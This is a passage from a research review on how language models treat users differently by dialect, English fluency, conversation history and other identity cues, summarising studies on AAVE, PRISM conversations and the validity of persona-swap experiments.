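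Models can also help by writing in the user's own voice. Fleisig and colleagues counted distinctive grammar and vocabulary in the messages and in GPT-3.5's replies. The replies kept 78% of the features of standard American English but only 3% of those of AAVE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found a similar preference for standard English in six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

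Whether a reply in standard English counts as a disparity depends on what the user wants. It replaces the user's voice if they are drafting a message to a friend, but may do no harm if they are asking for directions. Imitating the user's dialect can be worse. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to match the writer's style, ratings for stereotyping rose by 9% and those for comprehension fell by 6%. GPT-4 showed better comprehension when it imitated the messages, but raters found its imitations 18% more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's. One AAVE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot reproducing the dialect.

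### Native speakers, learners and degrees of fluency

People who learned English as a second language don't share a single dialect, so researchers have to decide what to vary. In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) had 124 native and non-native speakers write the prompts themselves. They showed the participants a task and the answer it should produce, and asked them to write the prompt in their own words. They then gave the resulting 12,519 prompts to five models.

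On questions with an objectively correct answer, the native speakers' advantage was tiny. GPT-4o answered 94% of their prompts correctly and 93% of the others. The difference was statistically significant for three of the five models, but it was no larger than about one percentage point for any model.

The advantage reversed when models guessed the rating behind a food review. GPT-4o was right for 84% of the non-native writers' reviews and 77% of the native writers'. The models more often took native speakers' reviews to be more positive than the writers had meant. Non-native speakers also did better overall on tasks that required longer text, but the scoring may partly explain this. The researchers measured how closely each answer resembled the model's answer to the original prompt, and non-native writers tended to keep the original sentence structure when paraphrasing, which could have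 made the answers more similar.

Telling the model about the writer had a much larger effect than the writing did. Reusens and colleagues instructed models to respond as if to a native or a non-native speaker, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. These are the results for Claude Sonnet on the objective questions:

| Who wrote the prompt | No label | Labelled native | Labelled non-native |
|---|---|---|---|
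| Native speaker | 87% | 88% | 63% |
| Non-native speaker | 87% | 87% | 63% |

The prompts were worded the same way in every column, so the 24-point loss came from the instruction. Sonnet answered some questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian, apparently to accommodate a foreigner, and the scoring counted only answers that followed the instructions. The loss therefore doesn't show that Sonnet lacked the knowledge to answer or had a lower opinion of these users. The same mistaken tailoring could also explain some of the losses with bios.

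Most of the writers rated their own English at C1 or C2, the two highest levels of the European scale. The small gap between native and non-native prompts is therefore weak evidence about people who struggle to write English.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to cover a wider range of fluency. They took prompts that real users had written to chatbots in Chinese, all for writing tasks such as drafting an email, editing a text or composing a story. The model then translated each prompt into English several times at different levels of skill. The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 variants.

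The levels come from a rubric that teachers use to mark essays by learners of English. It has five dimensions, each graded from 1 to 4:

- **Content:** how relevant and well developed the ideas are.
- **Organisation:** whether the ideas follow a clear order.
- **Vocabulary:** the range and accuracy of the words.
- **Language use:** grammar and sentence construction.
- **Mechanics:** spelling, punctuation, capitals and formatting.

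In one example, the prompt at the lowest level reads "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", while at the highest level the friend "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates". Both versions then ask for a reply of about 120 words that describes the food and recommends a dish.

Zhou and colleagues gave 5,000 of the variants to 34 open-weight models. The replies contained few spelling or grammar mistakes, no matter how many the prompt had. But prompts with weak content, organisation or vocabulary drew replies that were weaker in the same respects. A user with limited English who asks a chatbot to write an email may therefore get one that is correctly spelled but poorly organised.

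The evidence for this mirroring is weaker than the rest because it comes from only three models. It also depends on separating organisation from the other dimensions. Zhou and colleagues left organisation out of their analysis of overall quality because it overlapped too much with the other dimensions to have a reliable effect of its own.

A one-point rise in any of the four remaining dimensions of fluency went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the reply's overall quality, rated on a five-point scale. The rises were largest for content and mechanics. Each was smaller than the difference from using a model ten times larger, which scored about 0.21 points higher. But someone who struggles with English usually struggles in several ways at once. If the effects add up, a prompt at the top level in all four dimensions would get a reply about 0.8 to 1.4 points better than a prompt at the bottom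 level, which is a large difference on this scale.

### Who wrote the text, and whether its meaning survived

A test of dialect is only as good as its examples of the dialect. The studies obtained their texts in very different ways:

| Study | Non-standard text | Standard text | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues, matched pairs | Real AAVE tweets | Translations by people | Noisy text and other dialects as controls |
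| Fleisig and colleagues | Real letters, posts and messages | Real Reddit posts | Native speakers rated the replies, but the texts were not matched |
| Bui and colleagues | Dialect Wikipedia articles | Translations by GPT-4o | A native German speaker corrected every translation |
| Reusens and colleagues | Prompts by non-native speakers | Prompts by native speakers | The researchers removed invalid prompts |
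| Zhou and colleagues | Model-written English at low levels | Model-written English at high levels | People rated how well 100 translations kept the meaning |

A program can produce any number of matched pairs in synthetic dialect, but the dialect may not resemble what people write. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that model-written AAVE reflected stereotypes about African Americans and sounded more positive than text written by people. A test that uses such text could measure a model's reaction to a caricature, as tests with some bios do.

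Adding more dialect features to a text doesn't necessarily make it more like the real dialect. *DiaLLM* (2026) trained models to write in Australian, Indian and British English. The training method that used the most dialect features did not produce the text that a classifier most readily recognised as the intended variety. Real speakers use these features in certain combinations and places, which a list of features doesn't capture.

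A caricature of a dialect may exaggerate a model's reaction, but *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites evidence that synthetic AAVE understates the effects of the real dialect. The study therefore used Gemini to translate 17,495 real tweets into SAE. This keeps the dialect authentic but makes the SAE versions synthetic. If language models favour text written by language models, they would favour the SAE versions for a reason unrelated to dialect. Real tweets are also a narrow sample, and *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) uses recorded interviews with speakers instead.

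A rewrite must also keep the meaning, which changing even one word can alter. In AAVE, "she be drinking" means that she usually drinks. Translating it as "she is drinking" would change the claim to what she is doing now, so different answers to the two versions would be justified.

Yang checked for this with a model that converts texts into numbers and scores their similarity, where 1 means identical. Real AAVE tweets and their SAE versions scored 0.92 on average, while unrelated texts scored 0.41. When a set of rules produced the dialect version, the pairs scored above 0.98. The scores rule out gross mistranslation, but they don't show that every pair is equivalent. SAE tweets with a few letters swapped scored 0.956, higher than the real dialect, so the measure partly reflects how much of the wording changed.

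*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* checked more directly whether translation from AAVE into SAE had changed the sentiment. Gemini translated each SAE version back into AAVE, and a model labelled the sentiment of the original and the back-translation. If the labels matched, the translation had probably preserved the sentiment, and a different label for the SAE version would point to dialect. The paper limited this check to back-translations that AAVE speakers considered natural. One model, Gemma 3, gave the AAVE and SAE versions different labels in 15.1% of all pairs and 13.4% of the pairs that passed the checks, so mistranslation explains little of its inconsistency.

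FABLE is harder to defend on this point. In the human check, its translations scored 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, which is good but leaves room for some loss. More importantly, one of its five dimensions is content, and the lowest level calls for ideas that are vague, off-topic or too thin to evaluate. A vague request deserves a less specific answer from any helper. The grading model was given a full, fluent translation of the original prompt instead of the variant. This kept bad spelling from influencing the grades, but a reply could lose marks for not addressing a detail that was missing from its prompt.

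The result for mechanics is therefore more informative, since spelling and punctuation can vary without changing what the user asks for. It held when Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of prompts with similar meaning. But in the same comparison, better grammar was associated with slightly worse replies, which suggests that the analysis did not fully separate the dimensions. Their data are stronger evidence that less fluent prompts generally get worse replies than they are for any ranking of the causes.

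In medicine, clinicians' decisions can help show whether a change of style ought to matter. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) altered the gender, style or format of clinical case descriptions and compared models' treatment decisions with those of clinicians. When the clinical content stayed the same, changes of gender and style altered the models' recommendations more often than the clinicians', which suggests that some of the models' changes were unwarranted. But some rewritten descriptions may have hidden or played down clinical information, so not every changed recommendation was necessarily a mistake. The dataset also varies how a case is described, which is not quite the same as varying who asks for help.

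### Prejudice or difficulty understanding

Even with perfect translations, a worse answer could come from bias against the writer or from the model's difficulty processing a kind of writing that was less common in its training data.

For judgments about writers, the evidence favours prejudice over difficulty processing the text as the explanation. Hofmann and colleagues damaged the SAE tweets by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing letters and words. The models found this text much harder to predict than AAVE, yet it evoked the stereotypes only about half as strongly. An invented error, "he am going", did not evoke them at all. Indian English did not evoke them significantly, and Appalachian English evoked them about half as strongly as AAVE. Bui and colleagues found that German dialects also drew more bias than randomly damaged text on every trait except friendliness.

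This argument may not hold for current models, because Hofmann and colleagues ran these controls only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which are small and old by current standards. The controls also tested only what models predict about a writer, and the cause could be different when a model solves a problem for the writer.

Yang's results suggest that unfamiliarity contributes to the gap in reasoning. In 93% of pairs, the models were less certain what would come next in the AAVE version than in the SAE one. Models normally split words into pieces before processing them, but this doesn't fully explain the gap. When Yang made nine models read the text letter by letter, the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four, so the difficulty seems to lie in what the models learned. But the models' internal states also showed almost perfectly which dialect a prompt was in, so the models had the information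 that prejudice would require.

A further experiment could help to separate the causes. Researchers could ask a model to restate each AAVE request in SAE before answering it:

- If the restatement is wrong, the model did not understand the request.
- If the restatement is right but the answer is still worse than the answer to the SAE version, misunderstanding is an unlikely cause.
- If the answer improves when the model receives only its own restatement, the original wording was doing the harm, either by distracting the model or by revealing the writer's group.

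Reusens and colleagues kept the text of their prompts fixed and mislabelled the writer. Only what the model was told about the writer changed, so difficulty in reading the text could not explain the loss.

An AAVE speaker who gets a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is worse off whether the model misjudged the speaker or misunderstood the dialect. In the terms of Bohren and colleagues, a failure to understand a dialect would add to total discrimination even if the model never inferred anything about who was writing.

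The remedies differ, though. If the problem is comprehension, developers can train on more text by the people affected. They may need to do so at several stages, including the training of reward models, which score possible answers to teach a chatbot what people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models were substantially worse at predicting which text people preferred when it was in African American Language, another name for the dialect, and suggested that this was partly because of a lack of such text in their training data. A chatbot can also ask what the user meant before it answers.

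Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models processed AAVE better but showed stronger stereotypes about its speakers, so improving comprehension would not necessarily remove prejudice. Developers would have to measure and correct those stereotypes directly, and they would not find them by testing how a model describes named groups.

Translating every message into standard English before the model answers would make the request more familiar and hide the dialect cue. But it could also introduce mistakes, and it wouldn't work for users who want help with a text in their own dialect. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users can get better replies by refining their prompts. This is sensible advice for fluent writers, but it is hardest to follow for people who use the chatbot because they struggle with English.

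Strict matching can miss some unequal treatment because people who write differently also tend to write about different things. Hofmann and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with unrelated AAVE and SAE tweets. When asked whether a writer had a high or low IQ, the models chose "low" more often for AAVE by 4.7 percentage points with matched tweets and by 10.8 points with unmatched ones. The larger gap may come partly from the tweets' topics, and a test that only rewrites the same request cannot detect that effect.

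## Experiments that use real conversation histories and topics

Experiments with real conversation histories let a user's choice of topic affect the answer. The researcher takes a conversation between a chatbot and a person whose background is on record, adds a fixed question at the end, and notes the model's answer. The researcher repeats this with thousands of conversations and averages the answers for each group of users.

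This realism makes differences between groups harder to explain. In an ordinary persona swap, the researcher chooses the cue and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. In a real conversation history, the user chose the subject, wording and tone, all of which also shaped the chatbot's replies. If the average answers differ between groups, the comparison doesn't identify which feature of the conversations was responsible.

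### Two collections of conversations

Most of this work uses the PRISM dataset. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models in late 2023. The dataset contains a profile of every participant and 8,011 conversations, averaging 3.4 turns each. Participants wrote their own opening messages, but in about 60% of the conversations the researchers told them to discuss their values or something controversial.

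The participants' backgrounds partly predicted what they talked about. Kirk and colleagues sorted most of the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether some groups raised a topic more often than others. Of these comparisons, 11% were significant at a level that chance alone would reach 1% of the time. Older participants, for example, talked more about elections and travel. But the groups also overlapped considerably in what they discussed. In 84% of small clusters of similar messages, the participants who wrote them were at least as diverse as a random sample.

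The Community Alignment Dataset is larger. To build it, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, paid 3,603 people in five countries to choose between chatbot responses. Of the 26,521 English conversations, 19,981 began with one of 560 opening messages that the researchers supplied, so the topic was usually not the participant's own choice.

### Group differences and their size

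In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed each PRISM conversation before questions about salaries, medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits and politically charged facts. They wrote the questions so that the answer should not depend on who was asking. For instance, a salary question stated the job, the location and the applicant's education and experience. A doctor checked that the advice on each symptom should be the same for everyone.

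The researchers added no statement of identity, but the two models they tested, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, answered differently for different groups in all five areas. Both recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users, and both were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits. Older users were less likely than younger users to be advised to see a doctor about the same symptoms. The differences didn't always favour the more advantaged group, since Llama recommended higher salaries to women than to men.

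In some areas, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men. That figure doesn't measure how large each difference was. For yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues measured the probability of a "Yes" answer. With thousands of conversations per question, a test can detect a tiny shift in that probability, even if nearly everyone would get a "Yes". For medicine and law, they also selected the questions on which each model's answers were least certain, and those answers are the easiest to shift. The salary results are easier to interpret because they are in dollars, and the largest average difference was just over $400.

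In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how large the differences were in every area. They placed 50 of the questions from each area after the conversations from both datasets and recorded the answers of three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. Of their 240 comparisons, 136 were significant at a threshold where chance would produce two or three, so the group differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

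The differences are small, however. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. In the other areas, the average gap ranged from 0.66 percentage points for law to 2.22 for benefits. The largest single gap, 4.86 points for benefits, amounts to about two questions in 50.

Answers varied far more between individual conversations than between groups. Recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000, and the share of "Yes" answers by up to 50 percentage points. Adding any conversation history also tended to shift answers from the no-cue baseline by more than the difference between groups.

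The gaps were largest for region and ethnicity, and among the smallest for education and English proficiency. In contrast, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus lost up to 26 points of accuracy when a bio described a foreigner with little schooling. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested factual knowledge rather than advice. PRISM's participants also tend to be well educated, and all of them knew enough English to take part, so few would resemble Alexei. Still, the PRISM results don't support the idea that a large penalty for low schooling carries over from bios to ordinary conversations.

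### Whether models can tell who is writing

One explanation for the gaps is that a model works out the user's group from the conversation and adjusts its answer. To test whether a model can work out the group, Neplenbroek and colleagues gave PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6, a much more powerful model, and asked it to guess seven traits of the user. The scores below are F1 scores, which here amount to the percentage of correct guesses.

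| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the largest group | Guessing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 | 25.0 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |

Gender and English proficiency were the only traits for which Kimi did better than always guessing the largest group. For education, it did no better than chance. It guessed too often that users were young, male and native speakers, and it never guessed that anyone was 55 or older.

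A model may hold information that it doesn't express when asked, so the researchers also trained probes on Llama and Gemma. These probes are simple classifiers that predict the user's group from the numbers inside a model as it processes text. On data balanced between two groups, where guessing would score about 50, the best probes scored about 70. With all groups included, the best scored about 40. These scores were mostly above the baselines, so the models' internal states contain some information about the user, but not much.

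Both methods detected English proficiency better than any other trait, yet it was among the traits with the smallest gaps in advice. If models gave different advice because they detected a user's group, the traits they detected best should tend to show the largest gaps.

The tests may understate what models can infer in practice. Neplenbroek and colleagues turned off Kimi's step-by-step reasoning, and each guess relied on one short conversation. Zaman and Garimella tested a model on people's longer ChatGPT histories, and it did better.

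Models also guess users' demographics from much less information. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, that contained no information about the person asking. It then asked each model to infer the person's gender, race, social status, location and education. The right response was to decline. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most models guessed that the person was a man more often than a woman, and the guesses generally skewed towards White, well-off, urban and highly educated people. When models guessed that the person was a woman, they often cited a topic such as caregiving or travel planning.

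The models were asked to guess, so the experiment doesn't establish that they do so unprompted. Panda and colleagues looked for signs of unprompted guessing by comparing a model's ordinary answer with answers written for a man and for a woman. In the three models they tested, the ordinary answer was slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. This is weak evidence that the guesses affect wording, and it doesn't show that either gender got worse help.

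Inaccurate guesses about users could still affect advice. If a model assumes every user is a well-off city dweller, it gives everyone the same answer. That answer may suit a poor rural user less well, but a comparison between groups finds no gap. If a model assumes anyone who discusses job hunting is young, it may give a 50-year-old job seeker advice meant for a beginner. The low scores for guessing rule out accurate recognition as the main cause of the gaps in advice, but they don't rule out stereotyping. Researchers could test for stereotyping by grouping the conversations by the identity the model guesses, instead of the user's real identity, and checking whether the gaps grow.

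### Topic as a predictor of advice

Neplenbroek and colleagues next asked what best predicted the advice. They compared users' demographic traits with the conversation's topic, emotion, politeness, readability, sentence length and many other measures. Topic was generally the strongest predictor. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets or looking for work. Conversations about pets made models more likely to advise seeing a doctor.

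Topic was always the strongest predictor in the Community Alignment Dataset, whose 560 opening messages served as topics. PRISM has 22 broader topics, and topic was not always the strongest predictor there. For Qwen's salary advice, for example, the concreteness of the wording had a larger effect than any topic. The direction of an effect could also depend on the model. An earlier conversation about abortion made Gemma's legal answers more favourable to the user but Qwen's less favourable. It is hard to see any sensible reason for such effects.

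The researchers' main example concerns young people. In PRISM, younger users talk about job searches more often, and conversations about job searches lead to lower recommended salaries. As a result, younger users receive slightly lower recommendations on average. Suppose, with invented figures, that a job-search conversation lowers the recommendation by $1,000, and that such conversations make up 10% of younger users' conversations and 4% of older users'. The gap is then:

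(10% − 4%) × −$1,000 = −$60

The model can produce this gap without inferring anyone's age. But the real age gap may not be stable. Kearney and colleagues used the same PRISM conversations with other models and found that it was older users who received lower salary recommendations.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also compared pairs of users directly. The figures below give the average distance between the salaries that Gemma recommended to the two users in a pair:

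| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic increases the distance by $173 to $194, while changing the group increases it by $4 to $25. Most of the distance remains when the topic and group are both the same, so much of the variation comes from other details of the conversation.

The table records how far apart two recommendations are, regardless of which is higher, so the $25 is not the average gap between groups. Individual recommendations vary so much that a consistent gap between groups hardly changes the average distance. If the individual differences follow a bell curve, a steady gap of about $340 would raise that average from $1,483 to only about $1,508. The table is good evidence that topic matters more than group for any one user, but it is a poor measure of how much worse off a group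 is.

When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical model, the influence of demographic traits fell by only about 15%. Topic therefore explains differences between individual conversations much better than differences between groups. The broad topic categories in PRISM may hide part of topic's role, since a conversation about finding a first job and one about finding a senior post could both count as "job search".

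The Community Alignment Dataset allows a rough check of whether topic causes most of the group gaps. Its researchers supplied most of the opening messages, so topic should reveal less about the user, and gaps caused mainly by topic should be rarer than in PRISM. However, 57% of the comparisons were significant, compared with 56% in PRISM. This suggests that style or other content also contributes. Topic could still play an important role, because participants wrote their own later messages and the dataset is larger than PRISM, which makes small gaps easier to detect.

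### Social class and the use of chatbots

Topic could matter more for social class, which neither study of advice examined. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) surveyed 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and the United States and collected 6,482 prompts they had sent to chatbots. Participants placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder, which the researchers divided into lower, middle and upper class.

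Middle- and upper-class participants more often asked chatbots for help with writing, coding and data analysis, while lower-class participants more often brainstormed, chatted or asked general knowledge questions. The groups also asked different questions about the same subject. On money, for example, lower-class participants asked how to reduce debt, while upper-class participants asked how long to invest. Travel planning formed a distinct topic only among upper-class participants.

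Style differed too, though less clearly. Prompts averaged 27 words in the lower class and 18 in the upper class. Lower-class participants also used slightly more concrete words. They used more greetings and thanks as well, but that difference was not statistically significant. A simple classifier given only which words a prompt contained scored 39 at identifying the writer's class, compared with 25 for always guessing the largest group. A single prompt therefore provides some information about class, but not enough to identify it reliably.

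The topics in the study by Bassignana and colleagues closely match those that changed the salary advice in the experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues, where budgets lowered the recommended salary and luxury raised it. If both patterns hold in the same population, poorer users would tend to receive lower salary recommendations for the same job. Bassignana and colleagues didn't test whether the groups got different answers. An experiment could check this directly by adding the salary questions to conversations from people whose class is on record.

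### Topic as a confound or a route

Researchers disagree about how to count a gap in answer quality that arises because groups ask about different topics. They could treat topic as a confound and remove its effect, or treat it as one of the ways a group ends up with worse answers.

Conversation topic is arguably a confound. If a 22-year-old and a 55-year-old have the same conversation about looking for work and receive the same salary advice, the model has treated them alike. If younger people receive lower recommendations on average only because they have more of these conversations, age plays no part in the model's behaviour. Calling the result age bias would then misdescribe the fault and could lead developers to the wrong remedy. Neplenbroek and colleagues told Llama and Qwen to make sure their advice was not biased for or against any group. The number of significant gaps fell from 16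 to 9 for political questions, but only from 15 to 14 for benefits and not at all for salaries. Such an instruction would be expected to fail if the models are reacting to something other than group membership.

On this view, researchers should measure the gap between younger and older users who discussed the same topic, then average the gaps across topics. In the invented job-search example, the average would be zero.

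The opposing case draws on a legal argument about race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, criticises the usual definition of discrimination, which is the effect of changing a person's race while everything else stays the same. This definition assumes that race is separable from the rest of a person's life. Kohler-Hausmann argues that this is incompatible with the widely held view that racial categories are products of history, including slavery, segregation and unequal access to housing and jobs. On that view, skin colour and names only mark who belongs to a category, so changing the marker while holding a person's circumstances fixed leaves out much of what race is.

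The choice of what to hold fixed is therefore partly moral. Researchers who control for a factor are in effect deciding that it is a fair reason to treat people differently. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audits can provide evidence of discrimination, but argues that they do so because people already agree that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, not because the audit has isolated race.

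Kohler-Hausmann's article is about race in American policing and prosecution, so applying it to chatbots extends its argument. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) makes a similar criticism of causal diagrams that treat sex as a separate cause. The argument can also be extended to conversation topics. Poor people ask about debt because they are poor, so comparing them only with rich people who ask about debt removes part of the disadvantage from the measurement. Similarly, comparing only applicants with diplomas in the Griggs case would have left out the Black applicants whom the diploma rule excluded.

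On this view, researchers should measure the total gap, without adjusting for topic. They would use each group's own conversations, in the proportions in which they really occur, and compare the average answers. In the invented example, younger users would be $60 worse off.

Researchers often avoid the problem of switching race by studying the effect of perceived race instead. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in research on causal effects, and note that the effect is often equated with discrimination. That definition can miss a lot when a model responds to conversation histories. If the model mostly cannot tell which group a user belongs to, the effect of perceived membership will be close to zero, even when the groups receive different advice.

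Some of the total gap may be justified, which is a weakness of relying on it. A user who has just described losing a job may need different advice about benefits, and a group whose members lose their jobs more often should then receive different advice on average. Phenomenal World (2019) describes a compromise called path-specific effects, in which researchers measure each route from group to outcome separately and decide which routes are fair. This still treats race as a variable that can be switched at the top of a causal diagram, so it doesn't fully answer Kohler-Hausmann's objection, but it requires researchers to state their moral judgement about each route.

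The two sides should largely agree on what to do in the job-search example. The salary question already states the job and the applicant's experience, so an earlier conversation about looking for work gives little reason to recommend a lower salary. Doing so is an error for job seekers of every age, and correcting it would also close the part of the age gap that it causes. The dispute matters more when a topic is relevant to the question, because someone then has to decide how much the topic should change the answer. Reporting both the total gap and the gap within topics would show readers how much depends on that decision.

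### Questions that did not arise in the conversation

The models answered artificial exchanges that began with real histories. Nobody in PRISM asked for a starting salary in Washington after discussing abortion or a holiday in Japan. In ordinary use, people who ask about a salary offer have often been discussing work already, so the contrast between luxury travel and job hunting, which clearly affected Llama's advice, may seldom arise within a single conversation. It could matter more for a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, because a holiday plan from last month might still influence today's advice.

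The added question is also worded the same for everyone, which makes the answers comparable but removes differences in how people would phrase it themselves, including details they might leave out. The models could reply only with "Yes", "No" or a number, so the experiments cannot detect differences in tone, explanation or warnings.

Paid participants may not talk to a chatbot as they would at home, especially when their instructions suggest a controversial subject or supply the opening message. PRISM's instructions probably make political topics more common than they are in everyday use. Neither the $342 average nor the $883 maximum can be used as an estimate for real users, because a group's total gap depends on how often its members raise each topic. Only field studies can record the topics real users raise.

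## Direct comparisons of different cues for the same group

If a persona-swap experiment measures how a model treats a group, its conclusion should not depend on which cue the researcher picks. Real conversation histories have produced much smaller gaps between groups than bios have, but the studies being compared also used different models, questions and users. Two large studies from 2026 gave the same models the same questions and changed only how the prompt signalled the user's group.

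### What agreement between cues would look like

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) called for two kinds of evidence that a psychological test measures what it is intended to measure. Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same thing, and discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between measures of different things.

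Suppose a psychologist measures anxiety and sociability, each with a questionnaire and with ratings by friends. The two measures of anxiety should correlate more strongly with each other than the anxiety questionnaire does with the sociability questionnaire. If the two questionnaires correlate most strongly, the scores mostly reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

In a persona swap, the groups are the traits and the cues are the methods. A typically Black name and the label "Black" should change a model's answers in similar ways, and a typically White name should change them differently. If the two names have nearly the same effect and the label has a different one, the model is responding mainly to the form of the cue.

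### Four cues for race

Tonneau and colleagues ran this check on advice about health, salaries and the law. They expanded 501 questions by Kearney and colleagues into 14,440 and signalled the user's race in four ways:

- **Names:** a note in the style of a chatbot's memory, such as "User name is Tyrone", with names from three published lists.
- **Dialect:** the question itself, translated into AAVE by GPT-5 nano. A native speaker reviewed all 546 phrases that made up the translations and corrected two.
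- **Conversation histories:** real conversations by Black and White Americans from PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset.
- **Labels:** a memory note that states the group, such as "User is a Black male".

Names, histories and labels also signalled gender. In total, the researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

For each question, the researchers subtracted the model's average answer without a cue from its average answer with one. For each cue, this gave a list of shifts, one per question, and they calculated the correlation between the lists. A correlation of 1 means that two cues shift the answers to the same questions in the same direction and proportion, and a correlation of 0 means that their shifts are unrelated.

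| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, histories from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and labels | 0.84 |
| Same group, histories and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Same group, dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| Same group, all pairs of different kinds of cue | 0.66 |
| Different groups, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

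The last two rows show that a Black and a White user whose race was signalled in the same way got more similar shifts than two Black users whose race was signalled in different ways. A valid measure of treatment by race would show the reverse. Labels separated the groups best, but even with labels, the shifts for the two groups had a correlation of 0.89.

Some of the disagreement over dialect may be noise. Each question had about 100 versions with a Black name but only one in AAVE, so chance affects the dialect average far more, and noisy averages correlate less. This imbalance can't explain the difference between names and histories, because both averages cover about 100 versions of each question. Histories still correlated with other cues at only about 0.7.

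The form of the cue also had a large effect on the average answer. In a repeat test of GPT-5.2 with 150 questions per topic, the share of answers that advised seeing a doctor ranged from 72% to 92% across the conditions, and the average recommended salary ranged from $81,700 to $93,600. These averages varied far less across five runs of the same prompts, with standard deviations of at most 1.3 percentage points and $676.

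### Gaps that change direction

Tonneau and colleagues measured gaps between groups by dividing the average outcome for Black users by that for White users, separately for each cue, topic and model. A ratio of 1 means equal average outcomes.

In eight of the nine combinations of topic and model, at least one cue put Black users ahead and another put them behind, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two ratios did not overlap. For gender, the direction also reversed between cues in eight of the nine combinations.

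A study with a single cue would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of cues in 32.4% of the single-cue tests for race and 22.6% of those for gender.

The possible conclusions were an advantage for one group, an advantage for the other, or no difference. Some of the disagreements are about whether a gap exists, so these percentages overstate how often a single cue would get the direction of a gap wrong.

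The majority result may also be wrong. Three of the eight or so cues in each vote were lists of names, which produce almost identical results. On race, dialect disagreed with the majority in six of nine cases and histories in five, while names seldom did. Counting names three times would produce part of this pattern. If dialect and histories are closer to real use, the minority result could be the better measure.

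The dialect comparison also differs from the others because its baseline carries no cue. A Black name is compared with a White name, but the AAVE question is compared with the original question in standard English. The dialect ratio therefore includes any effect of simply rewriting the question. But reversals were just as common in the gender tests, which had no dialect cue, so this difference can't explain all of the instability.

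Most of the reversed gaps were small. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, the ratios ranged from 0.999 to 1.018. On a salary of $90,000, that range runs from $90 less for Black users to $1,620 more. The widest range for race was in OLMo's salary advice, from 0.920 to 1.006. When groups differ so little, the choice of cue can easily change which group appears to be favored.

### What models infer from each cue

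One reason for the disagreement is that some cues barely signal race to a model. Tonneau and colleagues gave the models the same prompts and told them to make a best guess at whether the user was Black, White or unknown. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a Black cue for which each model classified the user as Black.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
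| Dialect | 14.5 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Names, three lists | 4.7–11.2 | 0.0 | 8.6–35.6 |
| Histories, two datasets | 0.1–1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

If a swap of names finds no gap, the model may treat Black and White users alike, or it may not have inferred race from the names. The second possibility is especially concerning for histories, from which all three models identified fewer than 2% of Black users as Black. An experiment with histories still measures whether the two groups get different advice, but it provides almost no evidence of how a model treats users it has identified as Black.

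GPT-5.2 recognised about four times as many Black users from one list of names as from another, yet across the three models the lists shifted the answers in almost the same way. This suggests that most of the shift came from adding a note with a name to the prompt, rather than from the race the name signalled. A placebo swap with a note about something trivial would test that explanation.

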